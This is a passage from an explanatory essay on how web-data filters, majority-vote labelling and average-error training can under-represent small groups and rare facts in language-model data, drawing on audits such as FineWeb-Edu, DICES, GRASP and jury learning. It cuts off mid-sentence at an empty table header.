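where each x measures how much the document uses one sequence, each w is that sequence's weight, and b is a constant. A high score means that the document resembles the reference texts. The calculation does not check whether it is true.

In a newer design, a large language model reads a sample of pages and scores each from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running a large model on the whole web would cost too much, so developers train a small model to imitate its scores and use it to rate the remaining pages. They keep the pages that reach a threshold, often 3. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, describes FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) filtered this way. Models trained on it did better on tests of school and academic knowledge than models trained on another filtered collection, but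 worse on two tests of common sense. Filters improve models, but which filter looks best depends on the tests a developer chooses.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style affects the scores such classifiers give. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of the rewritten pages reached the threshold of 3 after originally scoring 2 or less. The rewriting was automatic and probably changed some of the content too. Still, the result suggests that when two people know the same thing, the one who writes more like an encyclopedia can have a better chance of getting it into a training set.

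### Whose pages the older filters preferred

Gururangan and colleagues needed text whose writers' circumstances they could estimate, so they collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They scored the articles with their copy of the GPT-3 filter and matched the schools to census data for the surrounding area.

Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The separate effects were small. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by one percentage point for each doubling of local home values, or for each 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. The combined effect could be larger. By the study's estimates, a school would score about 11 points higher than a similar one if its county were wholly urban rather than wholly rural, half of local adults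 had degrees rather than a fifth, and local homes cost four times as much.

Together, the measured factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter did not select for accuracy, since it gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources.

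The study measured scores on one unusual kind of writing, and did not train models to see how the differences affected their answers. Lucy and colleagues covered a much wider range of text. They ran ten filters, including several quality classifiers and four language detectors, on pages from the sites in *AboutMe*. To compare the classifiers, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and the copy of the GPT-3 filter removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages. When they instead kept only the top tenth, 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages remained.

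A site's topic explained more of its score on the quality classifiers than most other traits did, so home inspectors' sites probably scored low mainly because Wikipedia, books and news contain little about inspecting homes. Whatever the reason, a model's users go without what home inspectors know. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

The filters generally favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores, contrary to what critics might expect. The clearest geographic differences came from the language detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though every page in the study had already passed a first test for English. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language, and others contained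 local names that the software misclassified as a foreign language.

### Text by a group, text about it and imitations of it

Because auditors don't know who wrote the text, they often study its dialect instead. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. They compared 16 automated filters' scores for web pages in this variety with their scores for pages in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

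Their counts for two related collections roughly show the effect of an educational filter. A classifier labelled about 0.03 per cent of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that the filter keeps. This thirtyfold fall probably overstates the loss of real writing by Black Americans. Native speakers who checked documents the classifier had labelled in another collection, C4, found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which an educational filter should drop.

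Even the documents that did have such features were often imitations. The native speakers judged that 51 per cent of those in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be human writing, and others came from companies' social media accounts or from forum users who exaggerated the dialect. Adding more documents of this kind would raise the dialect's share of the data but teach a model a caricature of it. Filters also tended to rate transcripts of real conversations above song lyrics and tweets, but the web contains few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues therefore suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, as it does in the invented example.

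Other audits count mentions of a group, which doesn't show who wrote the text. An article about transgender people may be by a transgender author, a doctor or an opponent. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of named people in web pages before and after filtering. A filter based on a list of mainly sexual words removed 4.2 per cent of sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3 per cent of those that mentioned Western men. A GPT-3-style quality filter, with pages popular on Reddit as its reference, reversed the gap, removing 33.1 per cent for Western women and 44.6 per cent for Western men.

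If these percentages are applied to the number of mentions, women's share would fall from 21.5 to about 21.2 per cent with the word list and rise to about 24.7 per cent with the quality filter. A filter can therefore favour mentions of women while disfavouring the kind of writing that many women publish, or the reverse, and counting mentions cannot distinguish these cases.

Harm filters, which target abuse or sexual content instead of low quality, raise a similar problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on sentences about gender and regional origin in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, the filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Because of that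 restriction, the percentages are not removal rates for the web as a whole, and they partly reflect which filter reacts to which group. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. In a smaller sample, weighted towards cases where the automated systems disagreed, two student annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences the filters flagged.

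### Filters in 2026

Outsiders know little about the filters behind the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend not to release their filtering code or results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception, and describes filtering a pool of 245 billion raw web pages. Its developers found that a common set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the text in their science, code and mathematics collections, so they sorted pages by subject first and filtered each subject differently. They could see the problem because software can recognise mathematics. Checking whether a rule removes most of a particular group's writing is much harder, since the pages are not labelled with their authors' demographics.

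*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered web text with models trained on filtered versions. Unfiltered text gave the lowest average prediction error once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. A developer with enough computing power might therefore be able to keep text that filters now discard. But average error can fall without any benefit to a small group, and unfiltered text still has the gaps caused by unequal publishing and crawling.

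*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that quality classifiers derived from English ones performed as well as classifiers built for many languages from the start. The researchers found no bias towards English-centred content. However, scores shifted for languages that were not in the classifiers' training data. If a developer used one threshold for all languages, a downward shift would remove more of a language's pages even if they were just as good.

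### Collecting more

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. The foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice. The partners plan to build open datasets, measure progress with shared tests, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent.

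The coalition is calling for enough coverage of each language that AI works well for the people who speak it. A proportional collection would be only 0.4 per cent Amharic, which might not be enough. Recording voices could also capture phrases like the Malawian one, which no web crawler would find.

New data would still have to pass the developer's filters unless the developer exempted it. Some speakers of a language could also remain underrepresented, for example if most of the Amharic recordings come from educated people in Addis Ababa. And a collection drive that measures coverage by language would do little for a minority that shares a language with the majority. Most speakers of African American Language count as English speakers, and English already has more text than any other language.

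### Who decides what to collect

E.M. Lewis-Jong, head of the Mozilla Data Collective, a coalition partner, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools is that developers trained them on language data scraped from the internet. Scraping collects writing whether or not its author would have agreed. Lucy and colleagues point out that exclusion from training data is not always harmful, since some people would prefer that developers leave their work out.

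Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest alternative. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to govern its use. People who use the data should be able to show how they support the community, and the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. The alliance wrote the principles to complement the older FAIR principles for scientific data, which aim to make data easy to find and reuse but do not address who holds power over it.

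Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, gathered recordings of people reading aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used them to build speech recognition. It keeps control of the recordings and permits their use under its own licence, which it bases on the Māori idea of guardianship.

In its statement, the coalition promises consent, data sovereignty and local ownership, but also a shared layer of openly licensed data that every builder can use. A standard open licence lets anyone reuse the data for almost anything, and the community cannot withdraw permission from people who already have it. A community that accepts these terms gives up much of the authority described in the CARE principles. If it insists on control, fewer developers may use its data, so its members may wait longer for tools that work in their language.

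Some communities do not want outsiders to collect their knowledge at all. The knowledge may be sacred, or the right to tell a story may belong to certain families. Other communities may expect developers to profit from the data, or governments to use it for surveillance. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without the community's consent, even to improve representation, could threaten people's privacy and spread false ideas of how they speak. They also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Someone may want a model to understand their dialect but not to reply in it.

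It is not always clear who can refuse the use of a community's recordings as training data, and members of the community disagree about it. A council that withholds recordings also decides for the young speaker who wants a voice assistant in her grandmother's language. Individual consent does not fully solve this, because one person can agree to share a ceremony or story that belongs to many people.

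Requiring consent also makes the dataset a sample of volunteers, which can be skewed just as a citizens' assembly can, so a dataset that respects refusals may never match the population. If a developer treats a group's population share as a target, a refusal looks like a shortfall to make up from other sources, perhaps with text that other people wrote about the group. Recording refusals separately from accidental gaps would at least show which gaps the developer should leave unfilled.

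## How majority vote turns disagreement into one label

Developers can recruit raters to match the population, which they cannot do with the people who write web text. But if they then combine the raters' answers by majority vote, a small group can have much less influence on the labels than its share of the ratings would suggest.

### From five answers to one label

Suppose a developer is building a filter for abusive comments, and five raters read the same comment. One calls it abusive and four call it harmless. The developer's software counts the votes and stores the comment as "harmless". This record is identical to one where all five raters agreed, so a filter trained on it cannot learn that anybody objected.

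Other developers who reuse the dataset may be unable to recover the disagreement among raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail in released datasets: one label per item, the share of raters who chose each label, every rater's individual labels, or those labels with information about each rater's background. One label per item was the most common.

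*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, calls majority vote the standard way to resolve disagreement but does not count how many datasets use it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that majority vote was the most common method, used in 34 per cent of labelling datasets, while another 14 per cent relied on manual curation. The true share for majority vote could be a good deal higher, since 46 per cent of the datasets came with no clear account of how their builders settled disagreements. One well-known example of majority vote is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, according to *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). Some builders of language datasets went further and dropped every item on which raters disagreed.

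### Why a larger panel can silence a small group

Suppose 20 per cent of a large pool of raters belong to one group. On a certain kind of comment, its members always answer "abusive" and everyone else always answers "harmless". For each comment, the developer draws n raters at random (an odd number, to avoid ties) and stores the more popular answer. The group wins only when its members fill more than half of the panel, and the probability of that is

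P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of members on the panel and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With five raters, the chance of exactly three members is 5.12 per cent, of four 0.64 per cent and of five 0.03 per cent, which makes 5.8 per cent in all.

| Raters per comment | Group's average share of ratings | Votes the group wins |
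|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 21 | 20% | 0.1% |

The group wins a vote only when chance has given it far more seats on the panel than its share of the pool. This happens less often with larger panels, because they resemble the pool more closely. If a developer used quotas to put exactly one member of the group on every panel of five, the panels would be proportional, but the group would never win.

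The loss also affects the probabilities a model learns. If 20 per cent of raters think a comment of this kind is abusive, and five raters label each comment, a filter trained on the stored labels would learn that such a comment has about a 6 per cent chance of being abusive. This is one reason *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that recruiting diverse raters is not enough.

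Real groups seldom vote as a block. When views within groups are mixed, the result depends on the share of the whole pool that would answer "abusive". If 80 per cent of the small group and 30 per cent of everyone else would do so, that share is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40 per cent. "Abusive" then wins the majority vote 32 per cent of the time with five raters and 25 per cent with eleven. Larger panels still make the small group's usual view less likely to win, but the effect is weaker than with block voting.

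If 45 per cent of everyone else agreed with the group, 52 per cent of people overall would choose "abusive". That label would then win 54 per cent of majority votes with five raters and 55 per cent with eleven. In this example, adding raters makes the small group's usual view more likely to win when more than 42.5 per cent of everyone else shares it.

In the whole pool, 59 per cent of raters called the "lynching tree" exchange unsafe. A majority vote would therefore label it unsafe, which matches the view of most of the Black raters but not most of the White raters. If a developer had drawn only five raters at random, "unsafe" would have fallen short of a majority about one time in three.

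The arithmetic also depends on raters answering independently and on the developer drawing a new panel for every comment. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that developers often set no limit on how many items one person can label, so a dataset can mostly reflect the judgments of its busiest raters.

### Evidence of whose views the vote leaves out

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared majority labels with individual raters' answers in a dataset where 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. Agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It did not differ significantly by gender or politics. The racial gap was small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and roughly a third of all raters had very low agreement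 with the majority.

Most labelling tasks have only three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups on any one item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) therefore collected far more ratings per item, using chatbot conversations in which people tried to provoke an unsafe reply. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

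The remaining 104 raters were 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 White people. This is a coverage sample, and White people make up a much smaller share of it than of the US population, so a majority vote in DICES is not the one a proportional sample would produce. The pool was less balanced by age, with 49 of the 104 raters in Generation Z.

Even in this pool, the majority label differed from a safety expert's label on 34 per cent of conversations. Most of the disagreements, 30 per cent of all conversations, were cases where the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts worked for the company that ran the study, and their labels may be wrong. But the result shows that balancing the raters' demographics does not stop a majority vote from overriding warnings a specialist would take seriously.

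Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether members of demographic groups in DICES shared views. They measured how much members of a group agreed with one another and divided this by how much they agreed with everyone else. The resulting index is 1 when membership makes no difference to agreement, and higher when members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To see which results could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the index.

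| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

All five results were statistically significant, but only the one for White men remained so after correction for the number of tests, and that group had only nine people. Age and gender had no significant effect by themselves. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, against just under two to one in the whole pool, so their shared view leaned towards the more common answer. Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with one another, so no single vote could represent them.

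Agreement within these groups was also low, at most 0.238 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The example with mixed views is therefore more realistic than the one where everyone in a group votes the same way. Region had a clearer effect in D3CODE, whose raters came from 21 countries. The index was 1.361 for sub-Saharan Africans and 1.307 for North Americans, and both results remained significant after the correction.

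GRASP measures how much groups disagree, but not what they disagree about. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out by learning readable rules from the raters' labels. They used a language model to tag each DICES conversation with features, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot changing the subject. They then fitted rules of the form "unsafe if these features appear together" to each rater's labels, to the majority labels within each demographic group, and to the majority labels of the whole pool.

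In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials called the reply unsafe, while people from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. A rule combining a false claim, a kind tone and a change of subject captured this difference.

Most demographic groups had rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the majority called safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn these objections. The rules explained less of the dissent among Gen Z, women, White people and graduates. These were the largest groups in their categories, and their rules were closer to the majority's.

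Almost any group will disagree with the whole pool about something, but the study also found that simple rules could account for a sizeable part of the disagreement. Some of the rules may fit by chance, since there were only 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues also describe the data as having 123 raters, which includes the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so careless answers may have shaped some of the rules. The comparison counted only conversations that a group called unsafe and the majority called safe, not the reverse.

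Munir and colleagues write that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. That is plausible for pools in which White men are numerous and agree with one another, but the vote on the "lynching tree" exchange shows that majority voting doesn't inherently produce this result.

### The case for majority vote

Raters sometimes misread instructions, lose concentration or click through a task to get paid, and majority vote removes many of the resulting errors. If every comment has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 20 per cent of the time, a panel of five is right 94.2 per cent of the time and a panel of eleven 98.8 per cent. The same formula gives the small group's losses. The four-to-one vote in the example looks the same whether the fifth rater made a mistake or noticed an insult that the others missed.

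Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, proved when no other way of combining the votes could do better. In the simplest case, there are two possible labels and every rater has the same error rate ρ, which is below one half and does not depend on the true label. If ν is the share of items whose true label is "abusive", majority vote is optimal whenever

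ρ < ν < 1 − ρ

With an error rate of 20 per cent, majority vote is optimal as long as between 20 and 80 per cent of comments are abusive. If only 5 per cent were, a comment with three "abusive" votes out of five would have about a 17 per cent chance of being abusive, so the best rule would require four votes. This would make it even harder for a minority to get a comment flagged.

The proof assumes that each item has one true label and that raters who miss it are mistaken. This is reasonable for questions like whether a photograph shows a dog, although Fleisig and colleagues note that people can disagree even about images, for instance because an object's name varies by region. The assumption is much less reasonable for questions like whether a joke is offensive, because two careful people can understand the task and still disagree.

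### Telling error from disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it results from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. But a developer sees only the labels, which do not show why raters disagreed. Judging quality by agreement with other raters does not help, because it treats every dissenter as careless.

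Developers can check raters without relying on agreement by including control items so clear that no attentive person could reasonably disagree, measuring how long raters take, or comparing a rater's answers to closely related questions. These checks can also fail. For example, Aroyo and colleagues' check for identical answers would also flag someone who sincerely considered every conversation unsafe.

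Automated filters for careless or dishonest raters can remove even more minority opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that most of these filters were far better at detecting people who click at random than people who always click the same answer. On subjective questions, the careless raters were often less random than the honest ones. Filters that look for erratic or unusual answers can therefore keep people who always click "no" and remove honest people who disagree with the majority. With most filters, removing more raters reduced the variety of opinions without catching the careless ones more accurately.

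The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to try to remove unreliable answers while keeping disagreements that follow a pattern across groups. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true answers, the model recovered those answers better than traditional methods of combining labels. But a dissenter whose view is unusual within their own group could still look unreliable, and a developer who never asked about the relevant background could not use the method to protect people who share it.

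The rules that Oesterling and colleagues learned revealed two sources of disagreement. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer training could prevent this mistake. Other raters objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions did not settle whether this was acceptable, so the developer needed to decide and rewrite them. But rewriting instructions often means choosing between values, and a developer can make a real disagreement look like an error by writing one side's view into them.

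Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking raters for their reasons, which may reveal which kind of disagreement it is. Oesterling and colleagues warn that collecting explanations makes labelling much more expensive and that people are often poor at reporting how they reached a decision.

### Soft labels

A developer who does not want to discard the dissent can store a soft label, which records the share of raters who gave each answer. For the comment in the example, this is 0.2 for "abusive" and 0.8 for "harmless". If p is the model's predicted probability of "abusive", a common training method tries to minimise

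−0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = 0.2. With the majority label, the model would instead minimise −ln(1 − p), which pushes p towards 0.

A single soft label from five raters is not very precise. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the pool, about a third of random panels will include none of its members and record no dissent. Across many similar comments, however, the soft labels average 0.2, while the majority labels average 0.058.

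The developer still has to choose a cut-off, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the minority's ratings would again have no effect. A cut-off of 0.15 would remove the comment, but also comments that a fifth of raters had flagged by accident. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a soft label also doesn't show who disagrees. A score of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of every group objects, or that everyone in the group under attack objects and nobody else does.

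### Multi-annotator models

A multi-annotator model learns to predict each rater's label. In one common design, a shared part of the model processes the comment, and a separate part for each rater predicts that person's label. For a new comment like the one in the example, the model might predict one "abusive" and four "harmless". If developers know the raters' backgrounds, they can check whether the "abusive" labels come mainly from one group.

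But the developer still has to combine the predictions, and a majority vote among predicted answers discards dissent just as a vote among real answers does. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that detailed records about raters may make them identifiable. It also warns against using predictions in place of recruiting people from small groups, or as proof that everyone in a group holds the same opinion. It suggests using the predictions to find comments that more members of a particular community should be asked about.

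### Jury learning

In jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, the developer explicitly chooses whose views count by specifying the make-up of an imaginary jury, which has 12 members by default. The system then draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would judge the comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict.

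In their main application, raters scored toxicity from 0 to 4, and the system could classify a comment as toxic if a jury's average score was above 1. Suppose the system predicts a score of 3 for members of the small group in the example and 0 for everyone else. A roughly proportional jury would include two or three members of the group, so its average would be at most 0.75 and the comment would not be classified as toxic. With five members, the average would be 1.25 and it would be. If jurors instead cast yes-or-no votes and the majority decided, the group would need seven jurors. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse its verdict.

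Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, and tested their model on 5,000 comments held out from training. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters. Some improvement was inevitable, because the standard classifier gives one answer per comment and cannot match every rater when they disagree. Most of the improvement came from learning about individual raters. A version given only their demographic groups had an error of 0.81, which is consistent with demographics explaining a limited amount of the variation in ratings.

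The researchers also asked 18 online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 designs they could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original ratings, where 74 per cent of raters were White. These juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury affects the outcome, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and it may be that nobody from the groups concerned had seen the comments.

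Jury learning leaves the developer to decide who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues suggest varying the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's issues, but this treats group membership as a stand-in for relevant knowledge, and it is often a poor one. They defend the method for developers with good intentions, but a developer who wanted fewer complaints could just as easily choose a jury that rarely objects. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly point out that soft labels and multi-annotator models come with no clear principles for deciding whose disagreement to preserve.

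Fleisig and colleagues report that most studies of these alternatives still score them against majority or average labels. By that standard, a filter would be wrong to remove the comment in the example. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against the usual labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 when the researchers took account of raters outside the majority.

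## What training on average error does to a small group

Even if a developer keeps every rater's answer, training can still favour the majority. Most training adjusts a model until its average error on the data is as low as possible. Because every example counts equally, a group's influence depends on its share of the examples:

total error = (group A's share × group A's error) + (group B's share × group B's error) + …

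Overall error can therefore be low while a small group's error is very high. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this "representation disparity" and cite earlier research that found it in speech recognition, face recognition and automatic video captions.

### A model with one adjustable number

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, x, which it applies to everybody. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the population, and 0 suits its members best. Group B makes up the other 10 per cent, and 10 suits its members best. If the error is the squared distance from a group's ideal number, training on a proportional sample minimises

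0.9x² + 0.1(x − 10)²

which is lowest at x = 1.

| Training | x | Group A's error | Group B's error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sample | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Ten times the data, same proportions | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Equal weight for each group | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Model can see the group | 0 for A, 10 for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proportional data match the population, and training on them gives the lowest average error that a single number allows. More data in the same proportions doesn't help group B, because the formula stays the same. Weighting the groups equally, which has the same effect as using a coverage sample that is half A and half B, cuts group B's error by more than two-thirds. But it raises the population's average error from 9 to 25, because the error rises for group A, which makes up nine-tenths of the population.

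If a model can detect which group a user belongs to, it can give each group a different answer instead of a compromise. Large language models can often do this, since they have billions of adjustable numbers and a prompt may reveal a good deal about the user. For example, a question in Gujarati usually calls for an answer in Gujarati, even though most of the training text is in English. The conflict between groups returns when the prompt gives no sign of who is asking and the model gives its default answer.

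### How the loss function treats a minority view

The result also depends on the loss function, which is the developer's measure of error. Suppose 80 per cent of people think a waiter should get a 10 per cent tip, and the rest think 20 per cent. A model trained on their answers, without data on who gave which, could learn any of the following.

| What training minimises | What the model learns |
|---|---|
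| Log loss | "10" with probability 0.8, "20" with probability 0.2 |
| Squared error | 12 |
| Absolute error (distance from the person's answer) | 10 |
| Number of wrong answers | 10 |

Log loss, the measure from the soft-label example, is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a person's actual answer. It heavily penalises a model that almost rules out an answer some people give. In this example, the average log loss is 0.50 for a model that has learned the true split and 0.93 for one that gives "20" a probability of 0.01.

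A model trained to minimise squared error gives the mean of the answers. The minority shifts that mean, but to a figure that nobody in the example supports. If training instead minimises the number of wrong answers, the minority has no influence, because a model that always answers "10" is wrong 20 per cent of the time, while one that gives the two answers in their true proportions is wrong 32 per cent of the time.

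Minimizing average absolute error produces the median, which can change abruptly. Hashimoto and colleagues consider two groups who want −1 and 1. If the groups are the same size, every number from −1 to 1 is equally good, but if one group is even slightly larger, the best number is the one that group wants. A group that grows from 1 to 49 per cent of the data therefore gains nothing.

### Minority views that a default answer leaves out

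In pretraining, language models minimise log loss on the next token. With enough data and capacity, a model would learn that a fifth of the texts about tipping waiters recommend 20 per cent. (A fifth of the texts may be quite different from a fifth of the people.)

As with the split over the abusive post, the minority's answer can appear if software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but not if it always picks the most probable one. Developers can also choose a setting in between, a temperature below 1, which makes the likeliest tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a split of 80 to 20 becomes 94 to 6.

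The model still contains the minority view, and another prompt may bring it out. If most of the texts that recommend 20 per cent come from one country, mentioning that country should make "20" more likely. But users who don't know that people disagree have little reason to try a different prompt.

A model that picks the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most common view. Suppose 40 per cent of people answer a question "no", 35 per cent "yes, always" and 25 per cent "yes, sometimes". The most likely first word is "yes", at 60 per cent, so the model answers "yes, always", although more people answer "no".

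### How often a fact must appear

A model can also fail to learn a rare fact that nobody disputes. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They put short texts restating these facts into the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers), then tested the models with four-option questions. In English, accuracy was 34 per cent for facts that never appeared and 96 per cent for the most frequent ones. Accuracy rose quickly over a fact's first 300 or so appearances and levelled off at about 1,000.

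This puts small groups at a disadvantage even in proportional data. Suppose a fact that interests everyone in a country appears 10,000 times. A fact that interests only 1 per cent of people, each of whom mentions it just as often, would appear 100 times. A model like these would learn the first fact thoroughly and the second only partly.

Text in another language hardly makes up for this. In a model trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, an appearance in the other language was worth only 0.9 per cent of an appearance in the language of the question, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9 per cent. A fact that is well known to people who write in Arabic could therefore be missing from a model's English answers.

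Gaber and colleagues traced much of the problem to the two languages using different tokens. Even two copies of English shared almost no knowledge when each had its own set of tokens. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents during training raised the value of an appearance in the other language only to about 12.5 per cent at both model sizes.

A model also has to fit facts and other text into the same limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with web text. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily only when the biographies' share was above 30 per cent.

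Gu and colleagues attribute this to training on average error, which leads a model with limited capacity to learn whatever reduces that error most per unit of capacity. When a fact appears below a certain frequency, learning it reduces error less than using the same capacity for general patterns in web text, so the model learns the patterns instead.

This may also explain why 3,000 appearances were too few here when 300 had a large effect in the other experiment. Each biography appeared about once in 170 million tokens, compared with about once in 24 million for a fact that appeared 300 times in the other experiment. The biography experiment also had many more facts to learn and used a model about a fifth of the size.

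Larger models can learn rarer facts. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model ten times larger could learn facts that appeared about one-fourteenth as often. They found a similar trend in three families of publicly released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often facts appear. The leading models of 2026 are much larger than the ones in these experiments, so they can probably learn a fact from far fewer appearances, but a fact can still be too rare for them.

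A model can sometimes learn more from a dataset that contains fewer facts. In another test, a model with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy after training on 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero when the researchers discarded 37.5 per cent of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, but rose to about 40 per cent when they discarded 44 per cent. A developer with limited room for a community's writing might therefore have to choose which facts from it to repeat.

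A falling average error doesn't guarantee that a model is retaining facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes earlier research that describes facts as building up through many small updates and fading unless the training text repeats them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a test in which a one-billion-parameter model made 100 passes over new documents. Its prediction error fell and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Across the study's models, the best predictor of whether a model learned or kept a fact was how often the person, place or other entity it was about had appeared in pretraining. None of the models ever learned the facts about several of the rare entities.

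### Proportional and coverage samples in practice

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used real people's records to test how a sample's proportions affect a model. Some of their models predicted income in dollars, and others predicted whether each working Californian earned more than $50,000. Among people who did earn more than that, they measured the gap between the shares of White and Native American people whom each model identified correctly.

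| Training data | People | Overall accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
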